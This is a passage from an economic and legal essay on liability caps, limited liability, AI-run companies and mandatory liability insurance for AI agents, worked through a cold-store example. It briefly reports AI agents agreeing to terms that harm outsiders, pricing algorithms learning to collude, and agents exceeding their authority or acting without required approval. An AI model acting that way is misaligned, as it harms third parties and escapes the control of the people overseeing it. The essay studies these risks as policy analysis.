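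The correlation is consistent with Ringleb and Wiggins's explanation but does not establish it. Van 't Veld and colleagues show that small firms could also have entered on their own, because they can undercut larger rivals if they can leave part of a loss unpaid. They regard this as an addition to Ringleb and Wiggins's account, and cite a 1992 study of the same data that found more direct evidence of large firms giving up stages of production. Under either explanation, victims face firms with less money.

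The oil industry provides conflicting evidence. In 1990, after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska, the United States passed the Oil Pollution Act, which effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills. Van ’t Veld and colleagues describe a Texas trader who offered, for at least 10 cents a barrel, to buy refiners' oil and own it until it reached them, so that he would carry the liability. They also cite figures showing that single-ship companies' share of the ocean-going tankers in US trade rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the Act, so the Act cannot account for the whole increase.

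Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spill, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Brooks's explanation is that a nearly insolvent contractor is careless, and the company that hires it may still have to pay for some of the resulting accidents.

In a variation on the cold store example, a rich company can spend 8,000 a year to cut the chance of a 1,000,000 loss from 2% to 0.2%. If it does the work itself, care and expected harm cost it 10,000 a year. A contractor with 100,000 in assets would not take the precaution. If victims could never collect from the company, the company and contractor together would expect to pay only 2,000 a year, and contracting out would be worthwhile. But if victims could make the company pay the remaining 900,000 after more than about 44% of accidents, it would be cheaper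 for the company to do the work itself. Contracting out is least attractive when care is very effective and victims have a good chance of collecting from the company.

In *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills across American states between 1987 and 1995. They found that strict liability made spills rarer and less severe overall. In states with strict liability, however, smaller firms were associated with more spills, which suggests that those firms had specialized in riskier work. They add that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

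Together, the studies make it likely that some firms move hazardous work to smaller ones to avoid liability, but the scale is uncertain, and the studies also show that the opposite can happen. They are only indirect evidence about liability caps because they concern who does the work or owns the assets.

### What AI agents could change

New York's taxi owners put their medallions out of reach without AI, and a human lawyer could negotiate the cold-store cap. But AI agents could make such arrangements worthwhile in more cases.

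Cheaper bargaining matters most for small contracts. If every sum in the cold-store example were a hundred times smaller, the cap would save the two firms 152 a year, which would not pay for an hour of a lawyer's time but might pay for an AI agent's. Che and Spier similarly conclude that borrowers and lenders would protect more assets from victims if they could write better contracts, or if lenders could monitor borrowers more closely, because doing so is in their joint interest. Cheaper bargaining may have only a modest effect where standard forms already contain a low cap. AI agents could also adjust each cap to the customer's assets, or look for a business partner with very few assets.

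The problem would widen if new companies were cheap to set up. The operator with 2,000,000 gains nothing from shifting losses to its neighbours, because it has to pay for those losses in full. If it moves the cold store into a new company with 100,000, the 15,200 gain becomes available. AI agents could reduce the paperwork of setting up and running many such companies.

AI agents may also pursue their principals' profit more literally than people do, as they did in Yao and colleagues' hold-up experiment. Two agents might agree on terms that harm outsiders without being instructed to. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research showing that pricing algorithms can spontaneously learn to collude, which also lets the parties gain at outsiders' expense.

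Van 't Veld and colleagues show that liability instead favours large firms if safety improves enough with size, for instance if a firm twice as large has half as many accidents per unit of output. An AI company that tests one system for thousands of customers may have this advantage. Large, solvent suppliers might then do most of the risky work, although a cap could still keep their money from reaching victims.

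Reputation restrains some firms more than others. A contractor that runs hundreds of cold stores could lose business if the press reported that it had left a neighbourhood uncompensated, but a company formed last month has no reputation to lose. Even the large contractor's customers have little reason to complain about the cap beforehand, because it lowers their fees.

A principal could instruct its AI agent to refuse any cap that might leave outsiders unpaid. Such instructions can work. Sajja and Zimmermann found that an explicit ban made AI agents break far fewer contracts. But an operator that insisted on unlimited liability would pay at least 57,200 a year for a service its competitors could buy for 40,000, and would save only 2,000 in expected losses.

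Developers could also train AI agents to obey the law. That might prevent some of the worst conduct. Che and Spier note, for example, that it was illegal for taxi owners to borrow more against their medallions after a court had found them liable. But such training would not prevent the cold-store cap, because a cap between two businesses is usually lawful. An AI agent would refuse the cap only if it were also trained or instructed to consider the neighbours.

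## How contractual caps compare with limited liability companies

Owners who run a business through a company can limit what an accident costs them without negotiating with the people it might harm. Limited liability means that they can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. A liability cap does something similar, but it comes from a contract and binds different people.

| | Limited liability | Liability cap |
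|---|---|---|
| Source | A statute, once the owners register the company | A contract, once the other side agrees |
| Whom it binds | Every creditor, including accident victims | The other party to the contract |
| Whom it protects | The company's owners, but not the company itself | A party to the contract |
| How much victims or customers can claim | Everything the company owns | The sum in the contract |
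| Who can find out about it | Anyone who checks the company register | Usually only the parties |

The difference matters most when victims can sue the contractor directly. Suppose the contractor in the cold-store example moves its refrigeration work into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns, and leaves only 40,000 there. The subsidiary's contract with the operator has no cap. If the subsidiary's mistake then causes a leak, the neighbours' position depends on what they can prove:

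| Who runs the refrigeration | Neighbours collect if they cannot prove negligence | Neighbours collect if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy contractor, no cap | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wealthy contractor, cap of 40,000 | 140,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Subsidiary with 40,000, no cap | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The neighbours never agreed to the cap, so if they prove negligence, they can claim against everything a wealthy contractor owns. Even if they prove negligence against the subsidiary, it has only 40,000 to pay them, and its parent does not normally owe the rest. A thinly funded company therefore protects a contractor from third-party lawsuits better than a cap does.

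### Creditors with and without a choice

Voluntary creditors, such as banks, suppliers and customers, chose to deal with the company. Involuntary creditors, such as neighbours affected by a leak, have a claim only because the company harmed them.

Voluntary creditors can charge for the risk that limited liability places on them. Suppose a company borrows 100,000 from a bank for a year and has a 5% chance of failing and repaying nothing. Leaving ordinary interest aside, the bank breaks even on average if it asks for 105,263 at the end of the year. It can also demand a personal guarantee from the owner or refuse to lend, but neighbours whom the company might harm have none of these options.

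Without limited liability laws, a company's owners could still get much of the same protection by having each bank and supplier agree to claim only against the business. These agreements would work like liability caps. But owners could not make such agreements with every stranger the business might injure, so they would need a statute to protect them from accident victims' claims.

In the cold-store example, the operator is a voluntary creditor of the contractor and accepts the cap in return for a lower fee. The neighbours are involuntary creditors of the operator and get nothing in return for the cap.

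Some creditors fall in between. The caterer chose to rent space in the cold store, but it probably did not investigate the operator's finances first.

### Why companies have limited liability

The economic case for limited liability owes much to a 1985 article by Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, *Limited Liability and the Corporation*. Someone who buys one share in an airline can lose no more than its price. If shareholders also owed the airline's debts, a crash could cost them their savings. They would have to watch the managers closely, and also each other, because victims would pursue the richest shareholders first. Spreading their money across many companies would expose them to more lawsuits.

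Limited liability removes most of these costs, so companies can more easily raise money from many people who know little about the business. Easterbrook and Fischel accepted that it also encourages companies to take risks at the expense of people who cannot charge for bearing them.

### The case against it for accidents

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman argued that these benefits do not justify limited liability towards accident victims. They would keep limited liability towards contract creditors. For torts, each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to their shareholding (pro rata liability).

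Their example is a hotel fire that causes $200 million more damage than the hotel company can pay for. A wealthy investor owns 5% of the company, and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. The investor could owe the full $200 million under joint and several liability, but owes $10 million under the pro rata rule. Shareholders would no longer need to know how rich the others were, which removes one of Easterbrook and Fischel's objections.

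The disadvantage is that victims lose the share owed by any owner who cannot pay. If the cold-store operator had the same mix of owners and a 40,000 cap in its contract, the neighbours would be 860,000 short before any owner contributed. The wealthy investor would owe them 43,000, bringing the total they collect to 183,000.

A pro rata rule must also specify which shareholders pay, since people may sell their shares as soon as they hear of an accident. Charging whoever held shares when the harm occurred would be hard to administer when a substance like asbestos injures people over decades. Hansmann and Kraakman would charge those who held shares when victims filed their claims, when managers learned that claims were very likely, or when the company dissolved without a successor, whichever came first.

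Some risky small companies would close because they could not buy enough insurance and their owners would not risk their own money. Hansmann and Kraakman count this as an advantage, because victims had been subsidizing those companies.

Defenders of limited liability point out that few large companies go bankrupt over accidents. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that the number of bankruptcies understates the problem. If a company worth $3 billion does $10 billion of damage, its victims may settle for $2.5 billion, because they could never collect more than $3 billion. The company then survives, and the victims bear the remaining $7.5 billion.

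Other critics doubted that the rule could work. The law professor Janet Cooper Alexander argued that individual American states could not impose it, partly because their courts often lack power over shareholders who live elsewhere, but she thought a federal law might succeed. Hansmann and Kraakman replied to her in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*. Joseph Grundfest, another law professor, argued that investors beyond the reach of American courts would defeat the rule by buying the shares of risky companies.

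LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, shares the aim but objects that collecting from shareholders one by one could take thousands of lawsuits. LoPucki would instead impose liability on whoever controlled the company when the wrongful act occurred, which victims could usually enforce in a single case. The article also cites an estimate that the risks companies shift onto others through limited liability cost the American economy 20% of its annual output. That is far more than the studies of spills and pollution could establish.

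The practical objections to unlimited liability mostly concern companies with many scattered shareholders. A cold store is likely to have one owner or a few, and its neighbours could sue them all together. The harder problem for small companies is that the owners may be poor too. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that personal bankruptcy would still limit what owners pay, and that unlimited liability could encourage rich owners to sell risky businesses to people with few assets.

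### When courts make owners pay

Courts can already hold a company's owners liable for its debts in some cases, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Typical grounds are that the owners used the company for fraud or mixed its money with their own. Leaving the company with too little money can also count against them, but is seldom enough on its own.

In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued an owner of the taxi company. According to the complaint, he had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis that carried only the minimum insurance of $10,000. The New York Court of Appeals held that these facts were not enough to make him personally liable.

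Dividing a business in this way can greatly reduce what victims collect. A company that runs ten cold stores and has assets of 1,000,000 can pay in full for a leak at one of them. If the owner puts each store in a separate company with assets of 100,000, the neighbours of a store that leaks can collect at most 100,000 from its company.

In *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, Millon proposes that owners of a business likely to injure people should lose limited liability if they have not provided for a reasonable amount of compensation through insurance or cash reserves.

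#### Pollution after the Bestfoods ruling

A 1998 US Supreme Court decision made it possible to measure what happens when parent companies become harder to sue. Under a 1980 law known as Superfund, the owners and operators of a toxic site must pay to clean it up. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent counted as the operator of its subsidiary's site. Some required only that the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so, while others required the government and victims of the pollution to meet the usual test for piercing the corporate veil.

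In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent company is now liable only if a court pierces the corporate veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting facility. Ordinary supervision, such as appointing directors and approving budgets, does not make it liable.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used plants' reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003 to compare plants in regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with plants in regions that already had the narrow test. Their sample covered 6,953 parents with an average of 2.8 plants each, and they adjusted for differences between plants and for changes affecting particular parents or chemicals.

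Where parent companies gained protection from liability, their subsidiaries' plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years than plants in the comparison group. Production did not measurably increase, but the plants became at least 15% less likely to report pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes.

Two further results make it more likely that the ruling caused the change. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, did not pollute more. The increase was concentrated among subsidiaries with weaker payment records. Theory predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay.

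The study measures pounds of waste rather than the harm it did, and it relies on plants' own reports. Before the ruling, the plants that later gained protection had done more to reduce pollution than the other group. The ruling left other environmental laws in force, so limited liability could have a larger effect without regulatory oversight.

The results apply more to parent companies than to small shareholders. As Akey and Appel note, Easterbrook and Fischel themselves thought that many benefits of limited liability do not extend to parents, which can monitor a subsidiary more easily than a member of the public can monitor an airline. The study is indirect evidence about liability caps. It shows that care falls when a party with money no longer has to pay the liabilities of a party without it, but the plants and parents were not bargaining over a price.

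### Companies run by AI agents

An AI agent has no assets of its own and is not a legal person, so victims cannot usefully sue it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two ways to change this. The law could require every AI agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or firm that is responsible for everything it does. This would conflict with the usual reluctance to hold people liable for events they could not foresee or avoid. Alternatively, the law could let AI agents be sued in their own names, as companies are, but they would then need assets that a court could seize.

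Arbel and colleagues propose an AI-run company, the A-corp, that combines features of each approach. It could own property, make contracts and appear in court, but a public register would record its human owners. Its AI agents would sign their actions with private digital keys, and the register would hold the matching public keys to verify the signatures. Another firm could check almost instantly whether an AI agent was allowed to commit the A-corp to a contract worth $10,000, for example. Anything done with valid credentials would bind the A-corp, even if one of its AI agents had misused them.

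#### Should the owners of an A-corp have limited liability?

Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability as the starting point, for two reasons. They think existing law already covers many cases in which a person could have prevented the harm, such as when someone ordered it or carelessly built the AI system that caused it. If an owner could not have prevented the harm, making them pay would not deter anything. They also want people to have a reason to use A-corps instead of releasing anonymous AI agents.

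Owners still decide whether to run a risky business at all and how much money to leave in it, and the argument about deterrence does not account for either decision. An owner who had to pay for every leak would have a reason to close a cold store that did more harm than good, even if no amount of supervision could have prevented a particular leak.

Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could withdraw all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and dissolve it. American states commonly let creditors pursue former shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves, but Hansmann and Kraakman point out that many hazards stay hidden for longer.

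If limited liability proves to protect owners too much, Arbel and colleagues would accept wider liability for them. Courts could pierce the corporate veil more readily, or hold owners liable for what their A-corps do more often, as employers are liable for what their employees do. As a last resort, the law could remove limited liability from A-corps.

The register would help voluntary creditors most, because they could refuse to deal with an A-corp that seemed unable to pay. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no such choice, which is one reason Arbel and colleagues want registration to become compulsory.

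#### Warnings about companies without people

Arbel and colleagues report that LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) calls for a ban on companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime. One concern is that these companies would register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that countries could still control them by restricting access to domestic markets and to computing power.

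American states already face a similar temptation. Verstein, a law professor, argues that states compete for registration fees and gain by extending limited liability, even when victims lose more than companies save. Verstein proposes making states bear the costs of the limited liability they grant.

LoPucki's later proposal to make a company's controller liable might not work well for an A-corp. Liability would depend on actual control, so an owner who had left every decision to an AI system could argue that they had none. Owners might also supervise their AI agents less to avoid liability.

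Mitja Kovač applies Shavell's judgment-proof problem to machines in *Judgement-Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), warning that highly autonomous AI systems could undermine deterrence and compensation if they cannot pay for the harm they cause.

The problem would be worse if AI agents had no human owners. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes letting agents hold money and build reputations independently of any person. Human sponsors would be liable at first, but insurance and deposits would gradually take over. Xu also suggests that agents could pledge their reputations as collateral, which might deter misconduct but would not compensate anyone harmed by it.

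### A thin company with a capped contract

Limited liability and a cap can do more harm together than either does alone. Suppose the cold-store operator is an A-corp with 100,000 in assets, and its owner has several million. A mistake by the wealthy contractor causes a leak. The neighbours cannot prove negligence, so they sue the operator.

| Does the owner have limited liability? | Does the contract have a 40,000 cap? | Neighbours collect |
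|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1,000,000 |
| No | Yes | 1,000,000 |
| Yes | No | 1,000,000 |
| Yes | Yes | 140,000 |

If only the owner is protected, the operator can recover the full loss from the contractor and pass it on to the neighbours. If only the contractor is protected, the owner has to make up the difference. If both are protected, the neighbours lose 860,000 even though either the owner or the contractor could afford to pay them.

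A regulator who looked at each limit separately could miss this risk, because the company register would show an ordinary company and the contract would contain an ordinary cap. To see it, the regulator would have to compare the operator's assets and its claims on other firms with the harm a leak could cause.

If the contractor had neither been at fault nor breached the contract, the operator would normally have no claim against it. Limited liability alone would then leave the neighbours with 100,000, whatever the terms of the contract.

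For victims who have to rely on an insolvent defendant's claim against someone else, a cap resembles limited liability because it restricts what they can recover. A cap does not reduce their recovery if the defendant can pay or if they can sue the protected party directly, but limited liability still prevents them from collecting from the owners of a company that cannot pay. Banning caps would not stop a contractor from working through a thinly funded subsidiary, and making owners liable would protect victims only if the owners had money.

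## Mandatory liability insurance for AI agents

The cold store's neighbours go unpaid because nobody they can successfully sue has 1,000,000. A law could fix this by requiring the operator to carry liability insurance, which pays claims that others win against the policyholder. The neighbours would then collect in full, even if the operator's owners kept their limited liability and its AI agent accepted the 40,000 cap.

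### What the cover does to the cap

Suppose the operator must carry 1,000,000 of liability cover. If there is a leak, the insurer pays the neighbours. Whether the requirement also prevents leaks depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

A fair premium, which just covers the average claim, is 20,000 a year for the cold store without the precaution and 10,000 with it. With insurance, the precaution saves the operator 10,000 a year instead of 1,000, so the operator will pay the contractor 8,000 to take it, even though the cap leaves the contractor almost no reason of its own to take it. The insurer can also refuse to cover a store that lacks the precaution.

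An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over the policyholder's right to recover money from whoever was at fault (subrogation). The cap applies to the insurer as well as the operator, so the insurer can recover at most 40,000 from the contractor. Allowing for this recovery, the fair premium is 19,200 without the precaution and 9,600 with it.

| Expected yearly cost, with a 40,000 cap | No insurance | Insurer sees the precaution | Insurer cannot see it |
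|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2,000 | 17,600 | 19,200 |
| Contractor | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| Neighbours | 17,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Precaution taken? | No | Yes | No |

When the insurer can see the precaution, the two firms together pay 18,000, the same as they would without a cap. They therefore no longer gain 15,200 a year by agreeing to the cap.

When the insurer cannot see whether the operator has taken the precaution, it charges the same premium either way. The operator would be spending 8,000 to prevent a loss that the insurer bears, so it spends nothing. The neighbours still receive full compensation, but leaks are twice as likely as they would be with the precaution.

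Even then, the insurer can read the contract. If the cap were 900,000, the contractor would take the precaution to protect its own money, and the insurer would expect to pay only 1,000 a year after recoveries. The operator's premium would fall by 18,200, while the contractor's costs would rise by 16,200. Together, the firms would gain 2,000 a year from the higher cap, whereas without insurance they gain from a low one. This works only if the insurer can prove that the contractor was at fault or broke the contract, which may require access to the AI agent's logs.

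Requiring too little cover would solve only part of the problem. If the operator had to carry 500,000 of cover, the precaution would save it 5,000 in premiums and about 1,000 in its own expected losses. That is less than the precaution costs, so the operator would not buy it, and the neighbours would collect only around 600,000.

### Requiring assets instead of insurance

A simpler rule than mandatory insurance would let a firm run a cold store only if it owned enough to pay for a leak. Shavell compared the two requirements in 2005, in a model where the state can see how much people own but not how careful they are or how much they gain from the activity.

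An asset requirement keeps out the people with the least to lose, who have the weakest reasons to be careful or to avoid harmful activities. But it also keeps out poor people whose activity would be worth its risks, so Shavell finds that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm. The requirement also does not change how carefully people behave once they are admitted, since an operator with 100,000 who is allowed to open a cold store still has only 100,000 at stake.

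An insurance requirement admits anyone who can afford the premium. If insurers can observe how careful each operator is, it is better than the best minimum-asset requirement. Suppose the best minimum is 10,000 and precautions take effort, not money. Requiring 1,000,000 of cover would exclude the same operators, because the premium for a careful operator is 10,000. But every operator it admitted would behave as if they had 1,000,000 to lose.

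Mandatory insurance can still keep people out of activities that are worth more to them than the premium. Someone who owns 5,000 cannot pay a premium of 10,000, even if the activity is worth 15,000 to them. In Shavell's model, this can make it best to require less than full cover. Driving is the typical case, because much of its value is convenience, which cannot be used to pay a premium. Businesses may be able to borrow against their earnings to pay the premium, so Shavell concludes that full cover is best for them if insurers can observe how much care they take. A start-up that cannot borrow could still be excluded.

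#### When insurers cannot see care

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The usual kind affects people who could have paid for the harm themselves. Someone with $200,000 who would owe $100,000 for an accident has less reason to be careful after buying $80,000 of cover, because the accident would then cost them only $20,000.

Shavell points out that buying liability insurance can lead poor injurers to take less care. If a person with $200,000 faces $1,000,000 in liability and has $500,000 of cover, an accident takes everything they have, with or without insurance. But after paying a $30,000 premium, they have only $170,000 left to lose, so they take less care than they would uninsured.

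A small drop in what people stand to lose can change whether they take care. In one of Shavell's examples, restated in thousands, care costs $2,490 and cuts the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. Someone with $50,000 at stake saves an expected $2,500 by taking care, so they do. After paying a $1,000 insurance premium, the same person has $49,000 at stake and would save only $2,450, so they stop taking care. Requiring people to own $50,000 works better than requiring insurance in this example, because it keeps out poorer people who would be careless and leaves richer ones with their full reason to take care.

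In another example, compulsory insurance works better than a minimum-asset rule even though nobody can observe how careful people are. An activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, however careful people are. Two thirds of people would gain $5,000 from it and one third would gain $15,000, so only the second group should take part. A minimum-asset rule has to require $50,000 to deter the first group, which also excludes anyone in the second group who owns less. Full compulsory insurance costs $10,000, so the first group chooses not to take part, and anyone in the second group with $10,000 can.

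If insurers cannot tell carefully run AI agents from carelessly run ones, the main reasons to require insurance are that it compensates victims and discourages businesses whose risks outweigh their benefits.

### Can insurers do a regulator's job?

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists ways insurers can reduce moral hazard. They can charge riskier customers more, leave part of each loss with the policyholder (a deductible), monitor behaviour, require safety practices, or refuse to pay a policyholder who broke the rules. Trout adds that some insurers also fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation.

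Some of these tools work badly when the policyholder has few assets. Even if a deductible took everything the cold-store operator owned, the precaution would save it only 1,000 a year. Refusing to pay harms the neighbours, who did nothing wrong. Many compulsory schemes therefore make the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from the policyholder, but little can be recovered from an operator with 100,000. The insurer therefore has to rely on what it can do before an accident, through prices, inspections and conditions of cover.

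Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers prevent more losses than moral hazard causes. Insurance is most promising where other incentives to prevent harm are weak, such as when an injurer cannot pay or a company underestimates rare disasters. Even then, its effect depends on the policyholders, the kind of risk, the insurer and how insurers compete. Trout favours a narrow mandate requiring developers of the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophic risks, with a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Developers could not meet the mandate through a pure captive, an insurer that a firm sets up to cover only itself. Trout's employer underwrites AI insurance and could gain from such laws, although it did not fund the article.

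Sceptics cite markets where insurers underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. Trout takes these examples from a 2022 article by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw lessons for AI from cybersecurity in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

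Cybersecurity is a close comparison because software risks change quickly and outsiders cannot easily judge how well a firm controls them. *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance* (Faure and Li, 2022) notes that insurers have often been reluctant to cover digital risks for this reason. Finding out how a customer behaves may cost more than the insurer can recover in premiums. Monitoring would be harder still for the cold store, because the contractor controls the precaution and is not the insurer's customer.

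Insurers might find AI agents easier to monitor than people, since software can record each step it takes. An insurer would still need permission to read the records and some way to tell which behaviour is dangerous. It would also have to notice when an update changed the agent during the policy term.

The two sides are partly talking about different markets. Trout's case is strongest for a handful of large developers and an insurer that knows them well. An insurer with thousands of customers like the cold-store operator, each paying 10,000 a year, could not spend much on inspecting any of them. Trout ranks a broad, shallow mandate below a narrow, deep one. So even someone persuaded by the article would have little reason to expect a small compulsory policy for every AI agent to make agents much safer.

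#### Paying twice for the same loss

Many victims already have insurance. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that expanding the liability of businesses that sell AI would duplicate this cover. For example, a patient's health insurance may already pay for an injury. If liability insurance pays for it too, businesses pass the cost of the second policy on to the public through higher prices. Strict liability could then leave potential victims worse off, even if it made AI somewhat safer.

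Geistfeld objects to wider liability rather than to compulsory insurance, but a mandate can add to the same cost because it makes existing liability collectible. In the cold-store example, the precaution is worth 2,000 a year to society. If selling the policy, inspecting the store and handling claims adds more than 2,000 a year to what the parties would have spent anyway, the mandate costs more than it saves through better care. That threshold is only a fifth of the fair premium. Shavell cites a survey of American injury law in which victims received 42% of what defendants paid, with much of the rest going to lawyers.

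Geistfeld's argument is weaker where victims have no insurance for the loss. It also does not solve the incentive problem. If the neighbours' insurers pay for a leak and cannot recover the money, the neighbours pay for the risk through their premiums and the operator has no more reason to prevent leaks. Geistfeld accepts that stricter liability might reduce accidents, so the disagreement is about whether it would reduce them enough to justify the expense.

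### What insurers were selling in 2026

A mandate needs insurers who are willing to sell the cover. In 2026 many were looking for ways to avoid it.

A business like the cold-store operator would normally rely on a commercial general liability policy, which covers injuries to outsiders and damage to their property. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (harms such as defamation). Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes cover for injuries and damage from a firm's products or finished work.

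The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An AI agent built on a language model seems to fit that definition. If the operator's policy contained the broadest exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay for a leak the agent caused, and the amount the neighbours collect would fall back to 140,000.

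Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these forms, though nobody yet knew how many would adopt them. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, expected the exclusions to spread quickly but thought some insurers would prefer to cover AI for a higher premium. The insurer Berkley had introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) was warning brokers that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies and that most clients had not checked theirs.

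Cyber insurers have been more willing to keep AI within their existing policies. In August, Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a report by two Reuters journalists, found that most were clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. But most cyber policies pay only if there is a security breach, such as a hacker breaking in. An AI agent can expose data or shut down a system using access that its principal deliberately gave it, in which case there may be no breach. Insurers also have little claims history to use in setting prices.

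New policies use a different trigger. From January 1, 2027, the American insurer Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized businesses a policy that covers an "AI Incident". According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), such incidents include an AI tool exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing unsafe output. The policy can cover the business's own losses, such as payments an AI agent sent to the wrong place, as well as outsiders' claims for injury or property damage. Reports of the launch give no maximum payout, so a customer would have to check whether the policy could cover a loss as large as the neighbours' 1,000,000.

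Cowbell is also trying to assess how careful its customers are. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the insurer will look at how a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority they have and what controls apply to them. Businesses that use Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT can connect them to Cowbell's system. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to go further. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) describes its plan to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. These products are too new to have a claims record, but if they work, they would give insurers the information that Shavell's argument for compulsory cover depends on.

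The new cover is also optional, and firms with few assets have little reason to buy it. Cowbell will sell its policy on a "non-admitted" basis, so state regulators do not approve its terms and prices in the usual way. The state funds that pay claims when an insurer fails usually do not protect such policies. A compulsory scheme might therefore have to exclude them or set its own test of an insurer's financial strength.

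### The precedent of space launches

Mandatory insurance can coexist with limits on liability between businesses, as it does in American law on commercial space launches. That law requires launch participants to waive most claims against each other, and also requires cover for claims by third parties.

The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* requires mutual waivers for commercial launches licensed by the Federal Aviation Administration. The launch company, its customers and their contractors each agree to bear their own property losses and the injuries of their own employees. If a faulty engine destroys a satellite, the satellite's owner cannot sue the engine's maker. The waivers have the same effect as a liability cap of zero for those losses.

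The launch company must also insure against claims by people not involved in the launch. The FAA sets the amount by estimating the maximum probable loss, the largest loss it can reasonably expect. For these claims, it counts losses with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of occurring. The company never has to buy more than $500 million of this cover, plus up to $100 million of separate cover for damage to government property. Both limits fall if the world's insurers do not offer that much at a reasonable price.

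| Outsiders' claims from one licensed launch | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Up to the required cover, at most $500 million | The launch company's insurer |
| The next $1.5 billion, in 1989 dollars | The federal government, if Congress provides the money |
| Anything above that | The launch company |

The government's middle layer had grown with inflation to about $3 billion by 2013, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). SpaceNews reported that Congress has extended this layer through September 2028. Cackley told Congress that the company may buy extra insurance for the top layer but does not have to.

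The terms of the insurance matter as much as the amounts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility* rules require one policy to protect the launch company, its customers, all their contractors and the government, so an outsider does not have to work out which of them can pay. The insurer must still pay if a participant goes bankrupt, and it cannot cancel the policy over a missed premium. If one participant breaks the policy's conditions, the others keep their protection. A company can have a deductible only if it puts that money in escrow or otherwise shows that the money is available to pay claims.

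After paying, the insurer generally cannot recover the money from any of the participants. This avoids years of argument over whose part failed, but it removes one reason for a contractor to be careful. Launch companies and their suppliers have other reasons, since an explosion destroys their own property and damages their reputations, and the FAA reviews safety before it grants a licence. A contractor whose AI agent runs a cold store has less at stake, because it might lose only a 40,000 contract.

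In the cold store case, the launch rules would let the two firms keep their cap, or agree to no liability at all, as long as one policy for 1,000,000 covered them both. The operator's AI agent would arrange the policy as part of the deal, and the neighbours would not have to prove anything about the contractor.

Rocket launches are much easier to regulate than AI agents. There are few of them, each needs a licence, and the FAA can study the specific rocket and route. Companies must submit evidence of insurance at least 30 days before a launch, while two AI agents may make and complete a contract within seconds. The launch rules also cover only injury and property damage, so a similar law would not help the café that lost customers when the cold store closed.

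### Who would have to insure, and for how much?

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes. In the original example, a law that required the contractor but not the operator to insure would not help the neighbours, because they cannot prove a claim against the contractor. The contractor's insurer would owe only the capped 40,000, and would owe it to the operator. The duty to insure therefore has to fall on someone victims can successfully sue.

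Several firms may be liable for the same AI agent, and insuring all of them for the same harm would be wasteful. Faure and Li would place the duty to insure on the one party that controls the activity, as the law does with cars. Every car on European roads must have liability insurance, and an injured person can claim directly from its insurer. The insurer cannot use the driver's breach of the policy as a reason to refuse payment. If faulty software caused the crash, the insurer pays the victim and then seeks repayment from the software's maker. On this model, the duty would attach to the cold store, and the operator would have to meet it.

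Faure and Li would make insurance compulsory only where serious harm could leave the responsible party insolvent. An AI system that regulators call "high-risk" may not meet this test. A program that screens job applicants might deserve that label because it can discriminate, but it will not necessarily bankrupt the employer. An AI agent that orders office supplies for a large company usually would not need compulsory cover either. Shavell would usually exclude harm to a firm's own customers from the requirement, because prices already give the firm a reason to be safe.

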